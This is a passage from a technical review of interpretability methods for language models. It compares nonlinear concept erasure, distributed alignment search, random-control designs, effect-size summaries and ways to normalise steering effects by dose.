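Two edits can therefore have the same rank but different sizes, which matters when comparing concepts. Erasing either of two concepts with 18 classes would normally remove 17 dimensions, but if one lies along directions in which the representations vary widely for other reasons, erasing it by orthogonal projection will damage the representations more.

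Some of the increase in LEACE's own figures must come from other disruption, because three of the four Pythia models did worse after LEACE than the token-frequency predictor. Each edit is the smallest possible at its layer, but dozens of small edits in a row can add up to a large change.

### Nonlinear probes

A nonlinear probe can sometimes distinguish classes even when their means are equal. Suppose a coordinate is 1 or −1 for singular subjects and 3 or −3 for plural subjects, with both signs equally common. Both means are 0, but a probe that squares the coordinate can tell singular from plural every time. To prevent every possible probe from telling the classes apart, an edit would have to make the distribution of representations the same for each class.

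Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, tried to erase concepts with a single orthogonal projection. Their method, LEOPARD, lets the user choose how many dimensions to keep, then searches for the projection that makes the classes' distributions as similar as possible. A "cascaded" version first removes the dimensions that carry the linear information. They tested both versions on gender in BERT's representations of nearly 400,000 short biographies. They then measured how well one small neural network could predict gender from the edited representations, and how well another could predict the person's profession.

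| Dimensions removed, out of 768 | Gender, standard (%) | Profession, standard (%) | Gender, cascaded (%) | Profession, cascaded (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 168 | 95.6 | 79.1 | 86.3 | 76.7 |
| 368 | 91.6 | 78.4 | 72.6 | 73.7 |
| 618 | 82.1 | 75.5 | 55.9 | 65.5 |
| 718 | 69.0 | 67.9 | 54.1 | 54.1 |
| 758 | 58.8 | 53.4 | – | – |

With no edit, the small neural networks used as probes scored 99.4 per cent on gender and 80.0 per cent on profession, compared with 53.5 and 33.5 per cent for always giving the most common answer. After LEACE removed one dimension, they still scored 98.6 per cent on gender. In Belrose and colleagues' test on the same kind of representations, removing that one dimension was enough to bring a linear probe down to chance. Erasing gender from BERT therefore requires removing one dimension if the probe is linear and more than 600 if it is a small neural network.

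Even after 618 dimensions were removed, gender could still be read with 82.1 per cent accuracy in the standard version of the method, though it had almost vanished in the cascaded version. Saillenfest and Lemberger say that no rank is best for every purpose. They recommend choosing one by setting a limit on how readable the concept may remain or by looking for a plateau in the results.

Removing this much also damages other information, as the fall in profession accuracy shows. Some of that fall may be unavoidable, because profession and gender are correlated in the biographies. But anyone who used such an edit to measure a model's reliance on gender would face the same difficulty as with INLP.

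Nonlinear erasure can do much less damage if it isn't limited to a single projection. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) edits each representation separately. It trains a small neural network to predict the concept and finds the direction in which the network's prediction for that representation changes fastest. It keeps only the part of this direction along which nearby unedited representations also vary, so that the result still resembles what the model normally produces. It then moves the representation along that part by at most a fraction of the distance to those neighbours. It repeats this many times, retraining the network every eight rounds.

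The tests of MANCE covered three concepts (gender, safety and sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear) in 13 language models, for 39 combinations in total. Each test also tracked a control concept, such as profession when erasing gender, and allowed its accuracy to fall by at most 3 points. Under that limit, a nonlinear probe applied after LEACE was still, on average, 18.6 points more accurate than always guessing the most common answer. The strongest version of MANCE, which first applies LEACE and one other low-rank projection, reduced that average gap to 0.0 and stayed within the limit in 37 of the 39 combinations.

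An edit of this kind has no rank to compare, because it moves each representation in its own direction. We can still calculate its size, but edits with similar step sizes can still produce different results. When Avitan and colleagues dropped the restriction to nearby variation and gave every step the average multiplier from the full method, the probe's accuracy stayed 6 to 10 points above that of always guessing the most common answer, and in several combinations every version of the edit exceeded the damage limit.

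### Which probe is the right one?

To test whether a model uses a concept, an experimenter has to hide it from the layers after the edit. Linear guardedness doesn't guarantee this, because those layers are nonlinear. Belrose and colleagues defend linear erasure by arguing that networks seem to store many features in linear subspaces, and the large effects of scrubbing show that language models do rely on linearly readable information. A small effect is harder to interpret, because the model may still be using information about the concept that the erasure left behind.

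This can distort a ranking even if the experimenter uses the smallest linear edit for every concept. Avitan and colleagues report that linear methods are enough to erase sycophancy but not gender. If LEACE had a larger effect for sycophancy than for gender, that might be because it erased sycophancy more fully.

A count of the dimensions that must be removed to erase a concept has to name the type of probe used to check the erasure. Avitan and colleagues measured what was left with one type of small network, and a more powerful one might find more. Even testing with ever stronger probes doesn't settle whether a concept is gone, because in the worst case a representation could hold it in encrypted form. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical edit can hide a concept from every nonlinear probe and also preserve the rest of the representation, unless one knows in detail how the data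 arose.

### Dimensions needed to control a concept

Controlling a concept by swapping its value requires changing the model's behaviour in the right way, whereas erasing the concept only requires that a probe can no longer detect it.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) is the usual way to search for a subspace that gives this control. As *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) explains, DAS learns a rotation of the representation and copies a chosen number of the rotated coordinates from a source input into a base input. It adjusts the rotation until copying these coordinates changes the output as changing the concept should. The score is the share of swaps that produce the expected output. In standard DAS, the experimenter chooses the number of coordinates, while a variant called Boundless DAS learns it during training.

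Studies from 2026 use from 1 to 2,048 dimensions, partly because researchers choose the number in different ways. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) gives each variable one dimension because the variables have two values, and doesn't test other sizes. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) looks for a numerical subspace that works for both addition and subtraction, with both text and images. It compares 16, 22 and 32 dimensions and chooses 22, the smallest size that keeps at least 90 per cent of the 32-dimensional effect in all four conditions. Sixteen dimensions were enough in two of them. A lower threshold could have led to a choice of 16, and testing more than 32 dimensions could also have changed the result.

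Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, compared erasure and DAS on one concept, whether an answer to a question is correct. In five models, removing one direction left a probe no better than chance at detecting correct answers. They point out that this doesn't show the concept is one-dimensional, because removing one dimension is always enough to hide a two-class concept from a linear probe, however many dimensions the model's own mechanism uses.

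With DAS, they tried subspaces of 1 to 32 dimensions, and the best size was between 1 and 5 for each model. They take this as evidence that correctness has at most five causal dimensions. But the score barely changed with size. With one dimension, it was at most about 0.01 below its best, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The experiment used stored representations and tested whether a swap changed a classifier's verdict, so it doesn't show how many dimensions control what the models write.

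In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger, and measured the models' own answers. They used DAS to compare several accounts of how the models decide. On one account, the model combines two variables, the difference between the numbers and the difference between the units. On another, it first converts both quantities to a common scale. A third has four variables, one for each number and each unit.

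Tests that swap large subspaces can be misleading, because a swap that copies the entire representation from one source makes the model answer the source question. We then learn nothing about the concept from a perfect score. Sasaki and colleagues avoided this by taking each variable from a different source, so that the expected answer depended on a combination that no single source contained. When they replaced the learned rotations with random ones, the score fell to about chance, even with 512 dimensions per variable.

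They also checked whether subspace size could explain their ranking of the accounts. In the main experiment, every account had 1,024 dimensions split equally among its variables, so each variable had 512 in the two-variable accounts and 256 in the four-variable account. They repeated the test with totals of 256, 512 and 2,048, and the account based on differences came first every time. It also scored higher with 1,024 dimensions than the four-variable account did with 2,048, where both had 512 per variable.

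## What should the effect of removing a concept be compared with?

Random controls like those in the BERT experiments test the null hypothesis that a similar edit made at random does as much damage as removing the concept. Rejecting this hypothesis shows that the damage depends on where the edit was made as well as how much it removed.

A random edit can match the concept's edit in rank, length, the variance it removes or the procedure that produced it. Matching one usually leaves the others unmatched, and the choice of which to match can determine the result.

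### How much a random subspace captures

A random subspace of k dimensions captures, on average, k/d of a representation's squared length. To see why, pick d directions at random, all at right angles to each other. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared coordinates of a representation x along these directions add up to its squared length, ‖x‖². No direction is special, so each squared coordinate has the same expected value, ‖x‖²/d. Any k of the directions span a random k-dimensional subspace. If P is the projection onto that subspace, then on average

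E‖Px‖² = (k/d)‖x‖²

This is true of every x, so it doesn't matter how unevenly the representations are spread. It also applies to variance, because we can subtract the mean representation from each x first. In BERT, where d is 768, one random direction captures 0.13 per cent of the variance on average, and 17 capture 2.2 per cent.

A concept's directions usually capture far more variance than random directions do. Zhao (2025), in *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces*, measured this with 636 short sentences, each scored from −5 for despair to 5 for peace and compassion. In each of five sets of representations, Zhao used linear regression to find a direction that predicts the score. That direction held between 1.63 and 4.82 per cent of the variance, and in every set it held more than any of 500 random directions. Random directions averaged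 0.259 per cent in the narrowest representations, which had 384 dimensions, and 0.049 per cent in the widest, which had 2,048. These averages are almost exactly one divided by the number of dimensions. The learned direction held about 6 times as much variance as a typical random one in the narrowest representations and about 99 times as much in the widest.

### What each control holds constant

A rank-matched control, the kind used in the BERT experiments, does not match edit size, and the random edit will usually be much smaller. In Zhao's widest representations, projecting out a random direction would make an edit about 1/99 the size of the edit from projecting out the learned direction. A concept can therefore have a larger effect than this control just because it lies in a part of the representation that the model uses heavily, for whatever purpose.

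In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) removed a subspace linked to a reckless persona while training a model on bad advice, and compared the effect with that of removing a random subspace of the same rank. Nadaf acknowledges that this comparison cannot separate the effect of removing "this direction in particular" from that of removing "a direction the model measurably uses". Separating them would have required a random control that the model uses to a similar degree, which Nadaf did not run.

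A variance-matched control comes closer to that. It removes a random part of the representation that carries as much variance as the concept's directions. One way to build it is to remove more random dimensions, but then the ranks no longer match. By the k/d rule, matching one direction that holds 4.82 per cent of the variance in 2,048 dimensions takes about 99 random ones. The alternative is to keep the rank and favour directions along which the representations vary widely. For example, one can draw random vectors with the same covariance as the representations and discard any along which the variance is too far from the concept's.

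Matching for variance doesn't control what the removed directions encode. Directions with a lot of variance probably carry other information that the model needs, so removing them can substantially hurt its performance. The concept is then compared with other prominent parts of the representation, which is a harder test than comparing it with directions that have almost no variance. The test can be too hard if the model devotes a lot of variance to a concept because it relies on that concept, since matching for variance then hides some of the importance we wanted to measure.

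Norm-matched controls, which add a random vector of the same length as the original edit, suit steering and swaps because both add a vector to the representation. Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, tried to change which category a model assigns to an item. For the prompt "Paris is part of", they subtracted a vector for France, added one for Germany, and checked whether the model now gave "Germany" a higher probability than "France". In Llama 3.1 8B, 56 per cent of such edits succeeded, compared with 0.14 per cent of edits using random vectors of the same length.

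A model can be more sensitive to a concept vector than to a random vector of the same length. Llama 3.1 8B's hidden states have 4,096 dimensions, so on average only 1/4,096 of a random vector's squared length lies along any given direction that matters for the answer. Almost any vector built from relevant data should have a larger effect than a random one. A stricter control would be a vector of the same length that swaps two unrelated categories.

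Beating a norm-matched control also doesn't show which concept the vector changes. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) built steering vectors from multiple-choice questions in which the letters A, B and C stood for taboo, normal and expected behaviour, then gave the letters new meanings. The study subtracted the average effect of five random vectors of the same length from each result. Under one of the new schemes, the vectors still shifted the model towards the old target letter by 3.07 on a log-probability scale, and away from the intended meaning by 0.97. The vectors were far more effective than random ones, but they mainly controlled the choice of letter. A component with 15.4 per cent of each vector's squared length kept 96.3 per cent of the effect on letters.

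A shuffled-label control reassigns the labels at random and repeats the procedure with the same representations, number of classes, class sizes and fitting method. It shows what the method would find if the labels were pure noise, but it doesn't control how much variance the learned direction holds. In Zhao's experiment, directions learned from shuffled scores held less variance than the real direction but more than random ones. Zhao then removed each direction and trained a new linear probe to predict the true scores. In one set of representations, the probe explained 79.1 per cent of the variation in scores before any edit, 49.9 per cent after Zhao removed the real direction, and 78.9 per cent after Zhao removed a shuffled one. These figures don't measure the effect on any model's behaviour.

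For erasures based on class means, shuffling labels has nearly the same result as matching covariance. After shuffling, each class is a random sample of tokens. The averages of two random samples tend to differ most along the directions in which the representations vary most, so the control removes those directions more often.

Sakata and colleagues fitted their vectors to correct labels and shuffled only the labels of the test items. The accuracy of reading off an item's category fell from 0.74–0.84, depending on the model, to below 0.02. This is good evidence that the vectors distinguish individual categories, but shuffling labels after the vectors are fitted involves no edit, so it can't provide a baseline for an edit's effect.

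### One experiment with two verdicts

Kadir and Sonntag compared the same interventions with two kinds of control in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026). They studied attention heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes images and text. To learn how such models use images, researchers look for heads that attend to the part of an image a question is about, and they score heads in several ways. Kadir and Sonntag used 12 versions of the score and took the 100 highest-scoring heads from each.

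To test each set of heads by steering, they gave the model a grid of four photographs and a multiple-choice question. They forced the heads to attend to the photograph with the right answer, then to one with a wrong answer, and measured the difference in the probability of the right answer.

Kadir and Sonntag first compared each of the 12 chosen sets of heads with 20 random sets that had the same number of heads in every layer. None of the 12 beat all 20 of its random sets. They then compared the same measured effects with those of another 20 random sets, which also roughly matched how much each head attends to images. This time, four of the 12 beat every random set. An experimenter who used only one of these controls would have concluded either that none of the chosen sets was special or that four were.

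Kadir and Sonntag do not count the four as successes. The random sets in the second control varied about as widely as those in the first, and 20 draws are too few to establish significance across 12 comparisons. The choice of control mattered much less in another test, in which they stopped each set from attending to the image at all. Seven sets then lowered the probability of the right answer by more than any of the 20 random sets in either control, and the choice of control changed the result for only one set.

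### Difference, ratio, z-score and percentile

There are four common ways to compare a concept's effect with the effects of several random draws. The difference is the concept's effect minus the average random effect, and the ratio is the concept's effect divided by that average. The z-score is the difference divided by the standard deviation of the random effects. The percentile is the share of random draws with a smaller effect than the concept's.

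These can differ on which concept matters more. The table gives invented results for two concepts, each with 100 random draws. Effects are in points of accuracy lost.

| | Effect | Random average | Random standard deviation | Difference | Ratio | z-score | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept A | 30 | 10 | 5 | 20 | 3 | 4 | Above all 100 |
| Concept B | 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 20 | 19 | Above all 100 |

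Removing A lowers the model's accuracy 15 times as much as removing B does, yet B has the higher ratio and the higher z-score. A difference in intervention size could easily produce this pattern. If erasing B removes one dimension and erasing A removes hundreds, B's random controls will have almost no effect, and that effect will vary little between controls.

The difference at least has the same unit as the effect, but it corrects very little when the edits are small, because the random average is then close to zero. When the edits are very large, as with dependency labels in BERT, the random control does so much damage that removing the concept can add little more.

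Dividing the effect of removing a concept's direction by the effect of removing a random direction gives a ratio that depends heavily on a number close to zero. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) removed single directions for 17 concepts from 29 language models and measured how far this reduced the separation between each concept's two classes in the last layer. Removing the concept's direction reduced the separation by 66.3 per cent on average, compared with 0.07 per cent for a random direction. The median ratio was 2,552, but Henry declines to treat this as an effect size.

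The ratio of the concept's effect to the random effect depends on the model's width because of the k/d rule. The squared cosine between a random direction and the concept's direction averages 1/d, where d is the width, so the random effect shrinks as models get wider. Henry found that doubling a model's width roughly doubles the ratio. Suppose that removing a direction reduces separation by 60 per cent in a model with 512 dimensions and by 40 per cent in one with 4,096. If the random effects are exactly 1/d, the ratios are about 307 and 1,638, so the model with the smaller effect has a ratio about five times as high.

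Comparing concepts within one model and layer avoids this, because d is the same for all of them. But their ranks may still differ, and a random control of rank k has an expected share of k/d. If damage is proportional to that share, dividing the damage from removing a concept by the damage from its control amounts to dividing by the concept's rank.

The z-score also depends on the model's width, d. The squared cosine between a random direction and the concept's direction has a mean of 1/d and a standard deviation of about √2/d. If damage is proportional to this squared cosine, removing the concept's own direction gives a z-score of about d/√2. The same effect would therefore have a z-score of roughly 540 in a model with 768 dimensions and 2,900 in one with 4,096.

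Very large z-scores occur in practice. In *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models*, Steier (2026) studied models that predict the properties of molecules. He removed six features describing which elements a molecule contains, measured how well a linear probe could predict the molecule's properties from what remained, and repeated this with six columns of random numbers in place of the features. The z-scores ranged from −163 to −438. They are good evidence that the real features mattered more than random ones, but a score of −438 needn't mean a greater loss than one of −163, because the random results may have varied less. In eight of Henry's comparisons, the random effects did not vary measurably, which made the z-score infinite.

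Width does not distort percentiles in this way, and Henry relies on them instead of the ratio. In all 472 pairs of model and concept, removing the concept's direction reduced the separation more than removing any of the ten random directions did. This result excludes 21 pairs in which removing the concept's direction left the separation unchanged or increased it, so there was no reduction to compare.

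Percentiles can show that an effect is unlikely to be due to chance, but they don't measure its size. In a further experiment by Kadir and Sonntag, hiding the relevant photograph from one set of heads lowered the probability of the right answer by only 0.001 more than hiding another photograph did, out of a possible 0.716. This effect was still larger than that of all 100 random sets. Steering another set had an effect of 0.156, against a random average of 0.004, but 23 of the 100 random sets had an effect at least as large. Steering therefore ranks far ahead when effects are compared by their difference from the random average, even though hiding the photograph has the higher percentile.

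Percentiles also produce ties. Zhao compared probes trained to predict the sentence scores with 200 probes trained on shuffled labels. In all five sets of representations, the real probe outperformed all 200 and so had the same percentile, although the share of variation it explained ranged from 63 to 79 per cent.

The difference is the most useful of the four summaries for ranking concepts, because only it keeps the effect's size in a meaningful unit. The percentile helps check whether each difference could be due to chance.

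### How many random draws are enough?

A single random draw doesn't show how much random edits vary. Steering effects ranged from −0.34 to 0.84 across Kadir and Sonntag's 240 layer-matched random sets of heads, but only from −0.30 to 0.17 across the 12 sets they were testing. Comparison with just one random set could have made all 12 look effective or all 12 look useless, depending on the set. Two earlier studies of such heads each used one random set for comparison.

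The number of draws also limits how strong the evidence can be. The usual p-value for a comparison with random draws is

p = (b + 1)/(R + 1)

where R is the number of draws and b is the number that did at least as well as the concept. Even if the concept beats every draw, p can't be lower than 1/(R + 1). That is 0.09 for Henry's ten draws, so none of the 472 comparisons could reach the conventional threshold of 0.05 individually. With 19 draws, a single comparison can just reach it.

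Testing several concepts requires more draws, because each test is another chance for a false positive. The Holm correction, a standard safeguard, multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests. With m concepts, the number of draws, R, must be at least 20m − 1 for any result to be significant at the 0.05 level. That is 119 draws for six concepts and 239 for 12. Kadir and Sonntag drew 250 random sets for their two strongest masking results. Both results were stronger than those from all 250 sets, which gave a corrected p-value of 0.048.

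The number of draws needed to estimate the difference accurately depends on how much the random effects vary. In the masking test, the random effects for those two sets had a standard deviation of only 0.007, so almost any single draw would have shown that effects of 0.116 and 0.126 were unusual, but it took many draws to learn that the standard deviation was so small. The random effects varied much more under steering. For one of the same two sets, the average random effect over 20 draws was 0.147, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.024 to 0.271. Narrowing that interval to 0.02 either side of the average would take around 700 draws.

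Using more test questions can't make up for drawing too few random sets of heads. Kadir and Sonntag used 400 questions, which gave a fairly precise score for each set, but one random set's score can't be used to predict another's.

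## Should an effect be divided by the size of the intervention?

A total effect shows what a model would lose without a concept. Dividing it by the size of the intervention gives a rate, which shows how sensitive the model is to the concept. The rate is a reliable measure of sensitivity only if the effect grows in proportion to the size of the intervention, and ranking concepts by this rate gives results that depend on how size is measured.

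### Possible divisors

There are at least six candidates, and each comes with its own assumption about when two interventions are equally large.

| Divisor | One unit is | Assumption when comparing concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | One dimension removed | Every dimension matters equally |
| Variance removed | One per cent of the representations' variance | The model relies on directions in proportion to their variance |
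| Euclidean distance | One unit of movement in any direction | The model is equally sensitive in all directions |
| Whitened distance | One standard deviation of movement, after removing correlations between coordinates | Equally unusual movements are equally large |
| The concept's natural standard deviation | A typical difference in the concept's coordinate in ordinary text | A typical difference in one concept is equivalent to a typical difference in another |
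| KL divergence at the output | One nat of change in the model's predictions | Equal overall disruption means equal size |

When an effect is divided by the size of the intervention, the result depends on the unit used to measure that size, and changing the unit can change the result enormously. *Scaling regression inputs by dividing by two standard deviations* (Gelman, 2007) describes a regression that predicts the logarithm of men's earnings from their height. The slope is 0.024 with height in inches, 0.00096 in millimetres and 1,549 in miles. Directions in a representation nominally share a unit, but a distance of 1 along one direction may affect the model far more than the same distance along another.

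Moving a representation the same distance can also have a larger effect at one layer than at another, because the length of representations varies across layers and models. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) therefore sets the dose as a fraction of the length of the representation being changed, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. This works for methods that add a vector, but one of the other methods in the comparison rotates the representation, so its dose is an angle and has no equivalent on this scale.

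Dividing an effect by the steering vector's original length, as if that were the concept's natural unit, can exaggerate the importance of a concept whose examples disagree. A steering vector is often an average of differences between paired examples. Differences that point in different directions partly cancel out, which makes the vector shorter and the effect per unit of length larger. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), the datasets on which steering worked worst had individual differences that were, on average, more than four times as long as the resulting vector.

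Variance is also a doubtful guide to importance. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) found that trained steering vectors had only 1 to 2 per cent of their squared length in the tenth of dimensions with the most variance, where a random vector would have about 10 per cent. The useful directions found by training were therefore mostly outside the dimensions that vary most.

Whitened distance and distance in natural standard deviations differ when coordinates are correlated. In the four-point example that illustrated LEACE, the second coordinate takes the values 2, 0, 0 and −2. Its standard deviation is about 1.41, so a vertical push of 1 is 0.71 standard deviations. The whitened length of the same push is 1, because half of the second coordinate's variance comes from its correlation with the first and the whitened length depends only on the other half.

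### When effects are not proportional to size

Dividing an effect by the size of the intervention gives the same answer for small and large edits only if the effect is proportional to size. The random controls in the original amnesic probing experiment show that it can be far from proportional. Removing 133 random directions from BERT lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, or 0.011 points per direction. Removing 738 lowered it by 81.8 points, or 0.111 per direction. Because the directions were random, this tenfold difference comes from the size of the edit alone, and it also distorts the per-direction ranking of BERT's concepts.

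Redundancy is the likely reason. If a representation holds the same information in several places, accuracy falls little with the first removals and much more with later ones. In the earlier example of two interchangeable concepts, accuracy fell by 40 points only when both were removed. If they were instead two copies of one concept, each in one dimension, the effect per dimension would be 0 points for removing one copy and 20 points for removing both.

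Saturation distorts the quotient in the other direction. Suppose removing the first ten directions lowers accuracy by 38 points, almost to chance, and removing the next 90 lowers it by only 2 more. The effect per direction is 3.8 points after ten removals and 0.4 after a hundred, so the more thorough erasure looks weaker. Repeating an intervention at half the size is a simple check for both problems, but only a full dose–response curve shows where the effect levels off.

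### What a small push does

*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, 2026) uses two matrices to derive how the effect of steering depends on its size when the push is small enough. Steering is written as h + αv, where v is the direction and α the dose. The push changes the model's logits, the scores that the model converts into a probability for each token.

The first is the Jacobian, J, which has a row for each token in the vocabulary and a column for each dimension of the representation. Each entry is the rate at which one token's logit changes as one coordinate increases. Adding αv to the representation, for small α, therefore changes the logits by about αJv.

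The second, F, converts changes in logits into a change in the predicted distribution. If p is the vector of token probabilities, F is the matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ. For any vector u of changes in logits,

uᵀFu = Σ pᵢuᵢ² − (Σ pᵢuᵢ)²

This is the variance of the changes, with each token weighted by its probability. If every logit rises by the same amount, the variance is zero, and indeed the probabilities stay as they were. For small changes, the KL divergence is about half this variance. Substituting αJv for u gives

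KL ≈ (α²/2) · vᵀGv, where G = JᵀFJ

The number vᵀGv measures how sensitive the model's output is to a push along v. The KL divergence has no term proportional to the dose α because its minimum, zero, is at a dose of zero. Doubling a small dose therefore quadruples the divergence.

In the earlier example with only two words, "is" at 0.9 and "are" at 0.1, the formula is accurate for a small push but not for larger ones. If a push narrows the gap between their logits by δ, the formula gives a divergence of 0.045δ². With δ = 0.2 that is 0.0018, close to the exact value of 0.0019. Lowering "is" to 0.6 takes a δ of 1.79, for which the formula underestimates the divergence, giving 0.14 when the exact value is 0.23. It can also overestimate. If the push widens the gap by 5, the formula gives 1.13 and the exact value is 0.40. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) points out that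 neither quantity is an upper bound on the other in general.

Shafran and Geva tested the formula on four models (Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) by pushing representations along 64 random directions at 14 doses from 0.3 to 128. The predicted divergences closely tracked the observed ones. But random directions tend to have weak effects, so the formula will probably start to fail at a lower dose along a concept's direction.

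Those sensitive directions are few. The eigenvalues λ of G give the sensitivity along perpendicular directions, and Shafran and Geva calculate the effective number of sensitive directions as (Σλ)²/Σλ². If ten directions were equally sensitive and the rest had no effect, the result would be ten. The median was 23.3 for Qwen, 24.8 for Gemma, 30.1 for Mistral and 47.2 for Llama, or between 0.7 and 1.2 per cent of each model's dimensions. The number was between 8 and 13 in early layers and between 37 and 97 in late ones. Euclidean distance treats all the thousands of dimensions alike, so two pushes of the same length can differ greatly in effect.

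### A worked example

Suppose the directions for concepts A and B both have length 1. Concept A has a sensitivity, vᵀGv, of 0.02 and receives a dose of 4, while concept B has a sensitivity of 0.05 and receives a dose of 2.

| | Sensitivity | Dose | KL | KL ÷ dose | KL ÷ dose² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept A | 0.02 | 4 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Concept B | 0.05 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.025 |

A has the larger raw effect, but B ranks first when the effect is divided by either the dose or its square. Only the last column, which divides by the square, does not depend on the dose. Dividing by the dose leaves (α/2) · vᵀGv, which still grows with the dose α. At a dose of 6, A would have a divergence of 0.36, and dividing by the dose would give 0.06, putting A ahead of B without any change in the model.

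The right power of the dose to divide by depends on how the effect is measured. For small doses, KL divergence grows with the square of the dose and should be divided by that square, but the probability of a particular word changes in proportion to the dose, so that change should be divided by the dose itself. Dividing by the wrong power makes the ranking of concepts depend on the doses the experimenter chose.

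Even the last column depends on how we measure length. Doubling the length of v quadruples vᵀGv, so we must give A and B a common length before comparing them. The table uses Euclidean length. We could instead measure each push in the concept's natural standard deviations, which can reverse the order again.

### Capacity, responsiveness and alignment

KL divergence counts any change in the output, whether or not it has to do with the concept. Shafran and Geva therefore also measure how much a push raises the total probability of tokens associated with the concept, such as "cannot" and "won't" for refusal. Let r be a vector with a 1 for each of those tokens and a 0 for every other token. For a small push,

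change in probability ≈ α · σ(Jv) · σ(r) · Corr(r, Jv)

where σ is a standard deviation and Corr a correlation, both with tokens weighted by their probability. Shafran and Geva give the three factors names:

- Capacity, σ(Jv), is the square root of vᵀGv. It measures how strongly a push along v changes the output at all.
- Responsiveness, σ(r), measures how much room the context leaves for the concept. Because r contains only ones and zeros, it equals √(q(1 − q)), where q is the probability the concept's tokens already have. It is 0.5 when q is 0.5 and about 0.1 when q is 0.01, so the same push has about five times the effect in the first case.
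- Alignment, Corr(r, Jv), measures whether the push favours the concept's tokens over others. It ranges from −1 to 1.

They studied 50 concepts, including expressions of trust and geographic locations. For each one, they had GPT-4.1-mini write sentences that expressed the concept and neutral sentences. They used the tokens that appeared only in the first group as the concept's tokens, and the difference between the two groups' average representations as its direction.

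They then took 16,000 passages of web text, pushed the representation at one of the last eight positions, and measured the change in the concept's probability at the final position. For each factor, they compared the highest quarter of cases with the lowest. The effect was 84 per cent smaller when only capacity was low than when all three factors were high, and 95 per cent smaller when only responsiveness was low. Low alignment could turn the effect negative, so that pushing towards a concept made its tokens less likely.

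The factors can be highest at different positions in the same prompt. One example tests a push towards green at different positions in "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is". Capacity was highest at the last word, but alignment there was only 0.14, compared with 0.88 at the word "green". By the first-order calculation, a push at "green" raised the probability of answering "green" 3.2 times as much as a push at the last word.

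A concept's effect per unit of push depends on the context. When Shafran and Geva calculated the best direction for promoting the same concept in different contexts, the directions had a cosine similarity below 0.2 in most models. A direction taken from another context kept at most 40 per cent of the alignment of the best local one. An average over many contexts can still rank concepts, but the ranking may depend on which passages are tested. A concept whose tokens don't fit most of the passages will score low whatever the divisor. At doses that kept the text fluent, about 94.5 per cent of the added probability went to tokens already in the model's top 2.5 per cent.

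### Dividing by the change in output

Interventions of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts, so some researchers measure an intervention's size by how much it disturbs the model. Shafran and Geva found that concept directions made from differences in averages had 90 per cent more capacity than random directions of the same length. KL divergence grows with the square of capacity, so this difference implies roughly 3.6 times the divergence at the same dose.

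*SteerCheck* (2026) corrects for this by adjusting each steering vector's multiplier until the divergence on a set of neutral prompts is between 0.09 and 0.11. It then compares the vectors' effects on the behaviour of interest. The divergences are matched only for those prompts, that model and the 16 tokens over which the divergence is averaged.

For a small push, √(2 × KL) is about α times capacity. Dividing the change in the concept's probability by this quantity, with both measured at the same position, cancels capacity and leaves the product of the other two factors, responsiveness and alignment. The result is useful for finding out whether a vector promotes its concept specifically or just disturbs the model. It is a poor measure of how sensitive the model is to the concept, because capacity is a large part of that sensitivity. Dividing by the KL divergence itself, without the square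 root, also favors the concept with the gentlest push. At small doses, the numerator grows with the dose and the denominator with its square, so halving the dose doubles the quotient.

The divergence also includes the change that the experimenter wanted to produce. *FishBack* (2026) avoids this by excluding the concept's own tokens, rescaling the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, and measuring the divergence over those. Raising the probability of the target therefore doesn't increase the divisor.

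### The dispute over standardised effects

Dividing by a natural standard deviation has a long history in statistics, and statisticians still disagree about it. The University of Virginia Library's *The Shortcomings of Standardized Regression Coefficients* gives the example of a regression with one predictor in kilograms and another in years. The two raw coefficients aren't directly comparable, because each is the change in the outcome per unit of its own predictor. The usual remedy is to multiply each coefficient by its predictor's standard deviation and divide by the outcome's. The result is the change in the outcome, in standard deviations, when the predictor changes by one standard deviation.

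Greenland, Schlesselman and Criqui (1986) opposed standardising in *The fallacy of employing standardized regression coefficients and correlations*. The central objection is that standardising mixes the strength of an effect with the spread of the data, so two predictors with identical effects per unit get different scores if one varies more in the sample. Gelman cites a related point by King (1986) that widening a predictor's range changes its standardised coefficient even when the regression model stays the same. The statistician John Tukey wrote in 1969 that "only bad reasons seem to come to mind" for preferring correlations to unstandardised coefficients, a remark quoted in *A case against default effect sizes in sport and exercise science*.

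Newman and Browner defended standardised coefficients in the journal *Epidemiology* in 1991, and Greenland and four co-authors replied in the same issue. The main argument for standardised coefficients is that they don't depend on arbitrary units. Gelman accepts that standardising doesn't settle questions of cause or importance, but he thinks a routine rescaling is better than leaving each variable in whatever unit the data file uses.

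Gelman's example predicts where American voters place themselves on a seven-point scale from strong Democrat to strong Republican. On the raw scales, being African American shifts the prediction by 0.98 points, twice the 0.49 points for each step on a scale of the parents' party allegiance. But parents' allegiance can differ by several steps. When he rescales it so that one unit covers two standard deviations, its coefficient becomes 1.66, the larger of the two.

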